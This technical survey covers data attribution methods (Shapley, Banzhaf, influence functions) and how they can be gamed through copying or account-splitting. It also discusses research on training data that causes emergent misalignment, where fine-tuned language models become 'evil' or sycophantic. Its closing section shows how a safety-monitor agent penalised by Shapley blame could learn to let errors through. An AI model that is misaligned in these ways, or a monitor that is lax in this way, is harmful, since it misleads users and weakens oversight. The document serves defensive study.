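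When any one copy of a training example is enough to produce the effect, the copies form an OR game. If the effect has size 1 and there are k ≥ 2 copies, leave-one-out gives each copy a value of 0, Data Shapley gives 1/k, Data Banzhaf gives 1/2^(k−1), and Beta Shapley (4, 1) gives 4/(k+3).

| Copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Beta Shapley (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
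| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Sum over ten copies | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.08 |

### Copying data to earn more

When payments are based on Shapley values, sellers can also earn more by submitting copies of their data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and each gets a Shapley share of 1/2. If one of them submits the data twice, that seller's share rises to 2/3, although the buyer's model is no better. Submitting it nine times would raise the share to 9/10.

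| Rule | Copies submitted by A, B | Credit of A, B | A's fraction of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 50% |
| Shapley | 9, 1 | 9/10, 1/10 | 90% |
| Banzhaf | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 50% |
| Banzhaf | 9, 1 | 9/512, 1/512 | 90% |

Copying lowers A's credit under the Banzhaf value from 1/2 to about 0.02, which seems to discourage copying. But Banzhaf credits don't add up to the total, so a market that pays out a fixed sum has to rescale them. After rescaling, A gets 90%, just as under the Shapley value.

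Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a more general result. They assume that data adds less when more data is already present, and that a second copy adds nothing to a set that contains the first. In their example, an owner's data adds 3 alone, 2 on average alongside one other owner's data, and 1 alongside both. Their formulas give these totals for the owner:

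| Copies submitted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever order the examples are added in, only the first copy contributes anything. With more copies, one is more likely to be added early, when there is little other data and the gain is close to 3. The Shapley total therefore approaches the owner's solo effect, while the other two fall to 0.

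Providers can gain by splitting their data as well as by copying it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data is useful only in combination, so each gets a Shapley share of 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and both parts are necessary, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so that provider gets 2/3 in total. This example proves that no payment scheme can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and prevent providers from gaining by opening more accounts.

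Their remedy is to group near-identical examples into clusters and treat each cluster as a single cause. They tested it on an artificial classification task with eight providers, and divided the attacker's payment after each attack by the payment for honest behavior:

| Attack | Shapley by account | Unscaled Banzhaf by account | Shapley by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
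| Duplicating data and splitting it | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Clustering removes the gain from duplicating examples, but not the gain from splitting data across accounts without duplicating it, because there are no similar examples to detect. Preventing this kind of splitting requires evidence that the accounts belong to the same provider. A looser definition of similarity increased the gain from splitting even further (1.84), because it merged examples from unrelated providers and gave the attacker's extra accounts a larger share of each merged cluster.

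Another approach keeps the Shapley value but changes the value function. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with two parties who supplied images of digits, one of whom also submitted copies. When the value function was accuracy, the copying party's combined credit rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With the new value function, the two parties' credit stayed equal.

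### Asymmetric Data Shapley

The Shapley value gives an original and its copy equal credit because they have the same effect on the model. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, show that a firm could take half the value of a dataset by duplicating all of it. They propose sorting the examples into ordered classes, with originals before anything derived from them. An example's credit is the average gain from adding it, taken over all orders of its own class, with every earlier class already present. The credits within a class sum to the gain from adding the whole class to the earlier ones.

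If B's example is the original and A's nine are copies, B gets 1 and A gets nothing. If the market wrongly puts A's examples in the first class, A gets the 1 instead. The performance measurements are the same in both cases, so dividing the credit correctly depends entirely on knowing whose example came first. If A and B collected the same example independently, both belong in the first class, and either can again gain credit by adding copies to that class.

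Crediting data in order of arrival protects originals from copies, but it can also give originals too little credit. Suppose one firm supplies images that are useless without labels, and a second firm adds the labels later. The images add nothing when they arrive, so the labels get all the credit. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between them.

In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the method to services such as removing duplicates and checking labels. They take the order from records of how the data was produced, and measure how much the credits could vary when the records support more than one order. They found that ignoring how the data was produced shifted credit from useful sources to redundant derived data. But the calculation can't show whether the records are true. Burnat and Davidson raise this point about the priority-aware Shapley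 value, which also needs someone to supply an order, and suggest clustering instead when nobody can establish which example came first.

### Rankings that depend on free choices

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tested three choices that analysts often make without much justification:

- Small subsets: some training methods fail on very little data, so an analyst may treat any subset below a certain size as if the model were untrained. Diehl and Wilson tried thresholds up to 10% of the dataset.
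- Error measure: for models that predict a number, they used either the mean squared error (MSE) or its square root (RMSE).
- Cost of mistakes: for classifiers, they let a false positive count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as a true positive.

The second choice seems harmless because MSE and RMSE always agree on which of two models is better. But they can disagree about which example is more valuable. Suppose models trained on subsets of three examples have these errors:

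| Examples | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MSE | 100 | 64 | 81 | 100 | 64 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley credits for A and B are 28.8 and 27.8 if v is the reduction in MSE, but 1.8 and 2.8 if v is the reduction in RMSE. MSE gives more weight than RMSE to improvements on a bad model, which is where A helps most. The Banzhaf value also ranks A first under MSE and B first under RMSE. Leave-one-out ranks B above A under both measures, because its ranking depends only on how badly the model performs without each example, and MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order.

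Diehl and Wilson found large effects in real datasets. In a credit dataset, changing the treatment of small subsets could move the median example's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment. Across all datasets and choices, the option chosen could determine whether 2–5% of examples were removed by a filter that drops the lowest-ranked 10%. Data Banzhaf's rankings were much steadier than Data Shapley's when the treatment of small subsets changed, because Data Banzhaf gives those subsets little weight. Under the other two choices, its rankings were about as unstable as Data Shapley's.

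An analyst who wants to favor one contributor can exploit this. Credits are sums over subset sizes, so after training the models once, the analyst can try many thresholds with little extra computation and report the one most favorable to that contributor.

Tamine and colleagues compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score, another standard measure for classifiers. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

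| Dataset | Shapley | Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit dataset, Data Shapley tends to rank examples in opposite orders under two measures of the same classifier. Data Banzhaf's rankings changed less between measures on seven of the eight datasets tested, all except Pol. One proposed explanation is that Data Banzhaf puts most of its weight on medium-sized subsets of the training data. On the Titanic data, the two measures give the most similar estimates of an example's effect at those sizes.

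A ranking can be poor even if it stays the same across performance measures. For example, leave-one-out gives each of ten identical copies a credit of 0 under every measure. Comparing several rules takes little extra computation because they all use the same measurements. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about data used to align language models, where switching to another semivalue requires no additional training runs.

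### When Data Shapley is no better than random selection

The usual way to select data is to keep the examples with the highest credits. Suppose a dataset has ten copies of one example, which together are worth 1 as long as at least one is kept, and ten other examples that each add 0.15 independently. A developer who wants to drop ten of the twenty would lose the least by dropping nine copies and one other example, for a loss of 0.15.

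| Rule | Credit of each copy | Credit of each other example | Examples dropped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.15 | All ten copies | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.15 | All ten copies | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.15 | All ten copies | 1 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.31 | 0.15 | All ten others | 1.5 |

All four fail because they give identical copies identical credit, so the developer keeps all of the copies or none. Asymmetric Data Shapley would succeed if the developer knew which copy was the original. Leave-one-out would also succeed if the developer recalculated credits after each removal, because the last copy's credit rises to 1 once the others are gone.

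In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that selecting the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores was sometimes no better than choosing at random on ordinary datasets, and could be worse. They give two reasons. A single score doesn't show which validation questions an example helps with, so two examples with equal scores may be complementary or redundant. Adding up scores also assumes that choosing one example doesn't change the value of the next. Data Shapley did better on datasets with many wrong labels, because a mislabeled example tends to do harm whatever other examples are in the dataset.

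Their method, NASH, calculates each example's Shapley credit separately for every validation question. It then builds up a selection by repeatedly adding the example that most increases

Σ −e^(−λ · c_q), summed over all validation questions q

Here c_q is the total credit of the selected examples for question q, and λ sets how quickly further credit for the same question loses value. Suppose A and A′ are copies that each have a credit of 0.5 for question 1, and B has a credit of 0.4 for question 2. Selecting the two examples with the highest scores would pick A and A′. With λ = 1, NASH also picks A first. Adding A′ would then increase the sum by 0.24, while adding B would increase it by 0.33, so NASH picks B second.

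Averaging the credits over questions would remove this benefit. Because the Shapley value is linear, the average equals the Shapley credit for overall accuracy, which gives the original ranking again. Linearity is therefore a drawback when choosing a set of examples, although it is convenient for combining prompts.

NASH beat both random selection and Data Shapley at every selection size in the main experiments, which included fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 7B. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds once the credits were available. The choice of semivalue still mattered. Leave-one-out did worse than Shapley and Banzhaf even within NASH. Beta Shapley (4, 1) had an advantage when the selection was very small, because it measures what an example adds when there is little other data.

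### In-Run Data Shapley

Data Shapley normally describes a training procedure rather than a particular model, because it averages over models trained on many different subsets of the data. Random factors such as data order can change the results. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much each example contributed to one model during its training.

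At each training step, a model updates its weights using a small batch of examples. In-Run Data Shapley starts from the model's actual weights at that step and defines v(S) as the drop in validation loss that would have occurred if only the examples in S had contributed to the update. It computes Shapley credits for each step and adds them up over the run.

The simpler version of the method approximates the drop in loss by a straight line. An example's credit is then the learning rate times the dot product of the example's loss gradient and the validation loss gradient. Under this approximation, the examples in a batch don't interact, so every semivalue gives the same result, and each of ten copies in one batch gets as much credit as a single copy would.

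The more accurate version adds a curvature term, which restores the interactions. If n copies in a batch lower the validation loss by 10n − n², a single copy gets a credit of 9, while five copies get 5 each.

Copies in different batches don't share credit this way. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so a later copy gets credit only for what it adds to a model that has already learned from the first. This resembles asymmetric Data Shapley, except that the order comes from the training run and doesn't indicate who created the data.

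Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that about 16% of the pieces of text had negative credit. When they removed that text and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. General web text helped the model with mathematical text at the start of training, but its credit soon turned negative and later settled near zero. Training with the simpler version of their method for calculating credit took barely longer than ordinary training, and training with the more accurate version took about twice as long.

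The retraining result shows that the credits are useful for filtering data, but an individual credit doesn't predict what would happen if a developer retrained without that example. Removing the example would change the weights at every later step, but In-Run Data Shapley holds those weights at their values from the actual run.

### Payment, selection and explanation

The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed payment because its credits add up to the total (a property called efficiency). The calculation should treat owners or clusters of similar examples as the causes, rather than accounts, because one owner can easily create many accounts. Where reliable records show that one dataset derives from another, the asymmetric Shapley value prevents the copier from taking the original owner's share. The parties should also agree on the performance measure and the treatment of small subsets before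 anyone sees the credits, because otherwise whoever runs the calculation can choose them to decide who gets the most credit.

Data selection requires a score that changes as examples are added or removed, as in NASH or in leave-one-out recalculated after every removal. A fixed ranking is adequate mainly for removing examples that are harmful almost regardless of which other examples are in the set, such as mislabeled ones.

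The right measure for a causal explanation depends on the intervention. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one example and retraining, and its value of 0 for each of ten harmful copies is correct. To find out whether the repeated content caused the harm, the developer has to remove all ten copies together, which is leave-one-out with the group treated as a single cause. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. In-Run Data Shapley is suited to finding which examples moved this particular model toward the behavior during training.

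## Finding the training data behind misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in situations unrelated to those examples. Betley and co-workers described this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical or career advice. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the misbehaviour. One theory is that the model learned to imitate harmful characters earlier in its training, and the bad examples make it more likely to act like them.

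A developer whose model has become misaligned would want to know which of several thousand training examples to remove. Measuring each example's leave-one-out effect would take several thousand training runs, so researchers usually estimate these effects with influence functions.

### Influence functions

Let θ be the weights that minimise a model's average loss over n training examples, and let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a misaligned answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the estimate for an example z roughly as follows:

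1. Give z's loss a small extra weight ε. Each example normally has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.
2. After retraining, the model is at a new minimum, where the slope of the total loss is zero again. The weights must therefore have shifted just enough to cancel the slope that the extra weight on z added. This gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the slope of z's loss and H (the Hessian) describes how the average loss curves.
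3. Multiply by −1/n to get the shift in the weights from removing z.
4. Multiply that shift by the slope of φ to get the change in behaviour. The credit of z is the same number with the opposite sign:

credit of z ≈ −(1/n) · ∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of a neural network. H is also far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers either approximate it with EK-FAC or leave it out and compare the two slopes directly.

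To score a group of examples, researchers usually add up the credits of its members, which assumes that every interaction term is zero. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this assumption comes from the approximation, which treats both the shift in the weights and the change in φ as linear. The effects of actual retraining may not be linear.

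In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) score groups of training examples directly by computing one slope for each group's total loss. This made several attribution methods up to 10 to 50 times faster. For influence functions, a group's credit still equals the sum of its examples' individual credits, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. They also question whether a single example's leave-one-out effect means much in a very large dataset, since removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change the model by a statistically significant amount.

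### Ten interchangeable bad examples

Suppose ten bad examples each add 1 to a model's log-odds of giving a misaligned answer to some question. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a misaligned answer divided by the probability of any other answer.) Without the ten examples the log-odds are −5, a probability of 0.7%. With all ten they are +5, or 99.3%. The table shows how far the probability falls, in percentage points:

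| | Influence estimate | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one example | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Remove all ten | 6.6 | 98.7 |

Each example scores close to zero, although the ten together cause nearly all of the misaligned answers. The influence function is fairly accurate for one example, but adding up the ten estimates produces a large error, because the slope at 99.3% is close to zero and doesn't reflect the steep drop further down. The Shapley value would give each example 9.9 points.

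The choice of rule can change which examples the developer removes. Suppose the developer also counts misaligned answers to a second question, and an eleventh example alone raises that rate by 2 points. The eleventh example ranks first by influence score but last by Shapley value. If the developer removed every example with an influence score above 1 point, only the eleventh would go and the other ten would stay.

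The interaction disappears when measured in log-odds, as it did for the earlier pair of attention heads when measured in logits. Each example then gets a credit of 1 under either rule.

### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested influence functions on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained insecure code, dangerous medical advice, extreme political opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and ranked the examples by their estimated effect on a trait, either "evil" or sycophancy. They then removed the examples at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model, and had another language model score the retrained model's answers for that trait.

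An ordinary influence function measures how training examples affect a particular misaligned answer, so it can give high scores to examples that merely share a topic with that answer. Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, changes the measured quantity, φ, to the strength of the model's activation in a direction associated with the misaligned trait. In one case, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts). The ordinary method gave the most credit to topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave more to topics such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. In this report's terms, Concept Influence changes the value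 function but still calculates a group's credit by adding up the scores of its examples.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting where fine-tuning had produced it. Training only on the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. When Qwen was trained on insecure code, its evil score was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with the selected examples. Concept Influence generally separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions.

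Kowal and colleagues also derived the vector filter, a score that is much faster to compute. It measures how strongly an example activates the trait's direction in the model before fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong maths solutions, which don't look "evil", but it did best on a dataset of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of that dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

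### Which bad advice does the most harm

When half of a dataset is harmless, a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) therefore used datasets containing only bad examples. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and a rating below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers counted as aligned.

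They ranked the examples by influence and, separately, by the harmfulness score from WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe content. For each filter, they trained the model 12 times with different random seeds.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | about 45% |
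| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | 47% |

The results barely changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep training the same length. Two other datasets, of bad advice about cars and education, also showed a gap between removing the most and the least influential examples.

One of the most influential examples advised a jobseeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. More influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident. But ranking examples by these qualities worked less well than ranking them by influence. Paulo and colleagues don't have a convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

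Which examples were worst also depended on the model. Repeating the analysis on the same model with a different random seed produced scores that correlated with the originals at 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore recompute the scores rather than reuse the old list of dangerous examples.

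Paulo and colleagues note that influence scores can't reveal interactions between examples, but their retraining results suggest strong ones. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The misalignment rate reached up to 60% with the most influential 5% and was about 20% with the least influential 5%. Training the original model on only low-ranked examples makes it more misaligned, but removing the lowest-ranked 20% from the full dataset also increases misalignment. If we treat the low-ranked examples as one cause, they therefore increase misalignment under add-one-in and reduce it under leave-one-out. One possible reason is that they are mildly harmful but dilute more harmful examples.

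### A correction for pairs

Heo and colleagues add the curvature of φ to the influence function. Let δ be the estimated shift in the weights from removing a group S, which is still the sum of its members' shifts. Then

change in φ ≈ ∇φ · δ + ½ · δᵀ H_φ δ

where H_φ describes how φ curves. The first term is the ordinary sum of influences. Multiplying out the second gives a term for each member alone and a term δ_aᵀ H_φ δ_b for each pair a and b. The pair's term is large when removing either example would shift the weights in similar directions and φ curves strongly along them.

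In the case with ten interchangeable examples, the ordinary estimate of the drop was 6.6 points. The examples' own curvature terms add 3.3 points, and the 45 pairs add about 0.66 each, or 29.5 in total, which brings the new estimate to 39.4. This is much closer to the true drop of 98.7 points but still misses more than half of it, because it leaves out interactions among three or more examples.

Whether the plain sum is too high or too low depends on the effect being measured. Heo and colleagues mainly use the loss on test examples, which they treat as curving upward, so the correction reduces the predicted benefit of removing a group of similar harmful examples. A probability near 1 curves downward, so the correction increases the predicted effect of removing the group.

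For a simple classifier with two classes, they prove that

interaction of a and b = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) · similarity of a and b

up to a constant factor, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the true class (0 or 1). Two similar examples with the same label have a positive product, which means that they are redundant. Two similar examples with different labels have a negative product and complement each other, because together they show the model where the boundary between the classes lies.

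To test the correction, Heo and colleagues removed a random training example and its nearest neighbours, usually 400 examples in all, and retrained the model. They did this for 50 groups in each of six combinations of dataset and model, and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects. The plain sum correlated strongly with the actual effects on one set of handwritten digits and almost not at all on the harder tasks. The corrected estimate had a higher correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. The models were small. The groups were also chosen to be hard for the plain sum, so the gain would probably be smaller for random groups.

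The correction also improved data selection for a larger model. Each method selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the correction, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with the plain sum. On school maths problems the scores were 52.7, 46.8 and 19.4, in the same order. The plain sum probably did badly because it picked many similar examples, each with a high score. None of these experiments involved misaligned behaviour.

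### Exact interactions among eight groups

When the training data is divided into only a few groups, researchers can measure the interactions instead of estimating them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for a model that learned to solve arithmetic problems step by step. The researchers sorted the training problems by number of operators, from two to five, and split each set into two random halves, which gave eight groups and 256 possible subsets of those groups. They trained a model on every subset with three random seeds and tested its accuracy every two passes through the data.

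For each pair of groups i and j, they calculated

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

and averaged it over all 64 subsets S of the other six groups. When S is empty, this is the pair's interaction term.

Some of these averages changed sign during training. On problems with five operators, the interaction between the two halves of the five-operator data was positive around the time the model learned to solve them, but about −0.20 by the end of training. The model probably needed both halves at first to learn the skill in the time available, as in an AND game, and later could learn it from either half, as in an OR game. If so, leave-one-out would give each half a lot of credit at the earlier point and little at the end, although the data is the same.

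Credit for five-operator accuracy also moved between groups. Problems with three and four operators contributed most early on, and five-operator problems contributed most later. At one point, the best additive formula (a constant plus one fixed number per group) left about 66% of the variation between subsets unexplained. This had fallen to about 22% by the end.

For larger numbers of groups, Heidari and colleagues train on a small sample of the subsets and fit a tensor network, a compact formula that can represent interactions among many groups. They tested this on a task with 24 groups, several of which taught the same fact, by predicting the loss from removing every group that taught it. After 1,024 training runs, the typical error in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.74 for an additive formula and 1.40 for the best tensor network.

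The method's advantage was smaller or absent on some ordinary tasks. Heidari and colleagues didn't test it on emergent misalignment, where the useful groups aren't known in advance.

### What a filter-and-retrain test validates

A filter-and-retrain test shows whether the top-ranked examples, as a group, matter more than a random group of the same size. It uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying the highest score by a hundred would not change the result. Paulo and colleagues also ran a more detailed version, dividing the bad career advice into ten equal parts by influence and training a separate model on each. Misalignment mostly rose with influence, from about 20 percentage points below the random baseline to about 20 above it. This is good evidence that the order is informative throughout the dataset, but it doesn't test the size of any score. It also measures what each part does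 alone, while influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the full set.

Rankings can also pass the test even when they differ from one another. On three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37–0.45. The vector filter did best on the real conversations, although it doesn't estimate the effect of removing anything.

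Identifying bad training examples is a different task from finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence). But removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful.

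The drop in misalignment after removing training examples doesn't measure how much of the misalignment those examples were responsible for. Removing the most influential 20% of the career advice lowered misalignment from 45% to 40%, a drop of about a ninth. This doesn't mean those examples were responsible for only a ninth of the problem, since a quarter as many examples can produce a rate of up to 60% by themselves. Ranking examples well by influence also doesn't guarantee that removing the top ones will fix the model, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still unsafe to deploy.

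Predicting the effects of many different removals would be a stricter test, but it would not validate the shares. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of data, where training succeeds only if it includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group's exact Shapley value is ¼, so every pair has a combined credit of ½, but four of the six pairs succeed completely and the other two fail completely. The shares are correct by Shapley's definition, but they can't be used to predict which pairs work. The same problem appeared in another of their experiments, with eight groups, where one fitted formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, but adding up the Shapley values from the same formula gave only 0.39.

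## Blame and reward among agents that act together

Unlike training examples, agents can react to the credit they receive. If developers train a team of agents with rewards and penalties based on credit, the rule for dividing it affects both which agent is blamed for a failure and what the agents do next. An agent can therefore learn to behave worse even under a rule that divides the blame for a past failure sensibly.

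### A team's shortfall from its best joint policy

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that act over many steps and share one reward. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions in each situation. J is the total reward the team can expect from everyone's policies, with later rewards counting slightly less. The quantity to divide is the team's shortfall:

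Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual policies)

The value function Δ_S is how much J would rise if the agents in group S switched to the policies that work best together while all other agents kept their current policies. An agent counts as present once it has switched.

The simplest rule, marginal contribution, blames agent i for Δ_i, the gain from changing that agent alone. This is add-one-in when the changes are treated as the causes. If we treat the agents' faults as the causes, it is leave-one-out, because it measures the effect of removing one fault while the others remain. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same either way.

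Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the rules on several requirements. Efficiency and symmetry are the same as in Shapley's theorem, and what they call invariance is the null player axiom. Three others are new here:

- Validity: the total blame is never more than Δ.
- Rationality: a group's total blame is never more than Δ_S, the part of the shortfall the group could remove by itself.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.

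Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity because it compares an agent's actual result with the best result that agent could achieve. The best result doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, so any improvement in the actual result lowers the agent's blame by the size of that improvement.

### Why better behaviour can bring more blame

No rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The proof uses two agents that each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The team gets a reward of 0 if both choose 0. It gets 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination gives 0.9.

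1. Suppose both agents choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could remove all of it by switching to 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets a blame of 1.
2. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The team gets 0.9, so the shortfall falls to 1.1.
3. Agent 2 can no longer help, because every action it could take still gives 0.9. Its blame is 0 by invariance.
4. By efficiency, agent 1 gets the whole 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 although it made the team better off, which violates performance monotonicity.

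Agent 1's improvement also took away agent 2's ability to fix the problem, so agent 1 no longer shares the blame with anyone.

To get around this, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation, which gives up efficiency. It divides each group's Δ_S equally among the group's pivotal members, meaning those whose change would help at least one group. It then averages the results over all 2^n − 1 non-empty groups:

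blame of i = 1/(2^n − 1) · Σ Δ_S / (number of pivotal agents in S), summed over all groups S that contain i

Agents that aren't pivotal get 0. The total blame is the average of Δ_S, which can't exceed Δ, so the rule is valid. In the example from the proof, the rules give:

| Rule | Agent 1: before, after | Agent 2: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, Banzhaf | 1, 1.1 | 1, 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 2, 1.1 | 2, 0 |
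| Average participation | 1, 0.73 | 1, 0 |

Average participation lowers agent 1's blame here, but it is certain to do so only if the same agents remain pivotal after the change. If the reward of 0.9 were 0.1 instead, agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to 1.27.

### Four agents that must change together

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested how the rules cope when a fix requires coordination. In an idealised version of their test, a team of four has a shortfall of 1, which disappears if at least m of the agents change. The total blame is:

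| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Most blame that rationality allows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four agents are interchangeable, so every symmetric rule assigns them equal blame, but the rules differ in how much blame they assign in total. When a fix requires two or more agents, marginal contribution assigns no blame, so a developer who used it to set training penalties would give the agents no reason to change. Rationality also leads to no blame, because no agent could remove any of the shortfall alone. The Banzhaf value assigns more blame than there is shortfall when a fix requires two or three agents.

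In the actual test, the agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the combined weight of those that changed had to reach a threshold. For m = 2 the threshold was 7, so agents 3 and 4 were the only pair that could fix the problem. The Banzhaf total is 1.25 times the shortfall, which still violates validity. The Shapley value gives agent 4 7/12 of the blame, agent 3 3/12, and the other two 1/12 each.

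### An agent that can override another

In another experiment, two agents controlled one figure on a grid with dangerous squares. Agent 1 steered, sometimes badly, and agent 2 could override any move with the correct one but incurred a small penalty each time. Agent 2 learned when to intervene from a model of agent 1's behaviour, and Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how accurate that model was.

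An accurate model gives agent 2 the best policy for the team. Marginal contribution and average participation gave agent 2 the least blame in that case, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values did not. Their formula for two agents suggests why. Write J(a, b) for the team's expected reward when agent 1 follows policy a and agent 2 follows policy b. Then

blame of agent 2 = ½ · [ J(actual, best) − J(actual, actual) ] + ½ · [ J(best, best) − J(best, actual) ]

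The first bracket is 0 when agent 2 responds perfectly to the real agent 1. The second measures how agent 2 would do alongside a flawless agent 1, where intervening only makes the result worse. Agent 2 can therefore lower its Shapley blame by intervening less often than it should. This is a serious flaw if agent 2 is a safety monitor, because a developer who penalised it by Shapley value would train it to let some errors through.

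### When the auditor is unsure what the agents did

An auditor often has only an estimate of each agent's policy. When Triantafyllou and colleagues put such estimates directly into the Shapley formula, the result was typically too much blame for an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They propose computing an agent's blame under every policy that fits the evidence and using the lowest figure. They call the resulting guarantee against excess blame Blackstone consistency, after the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

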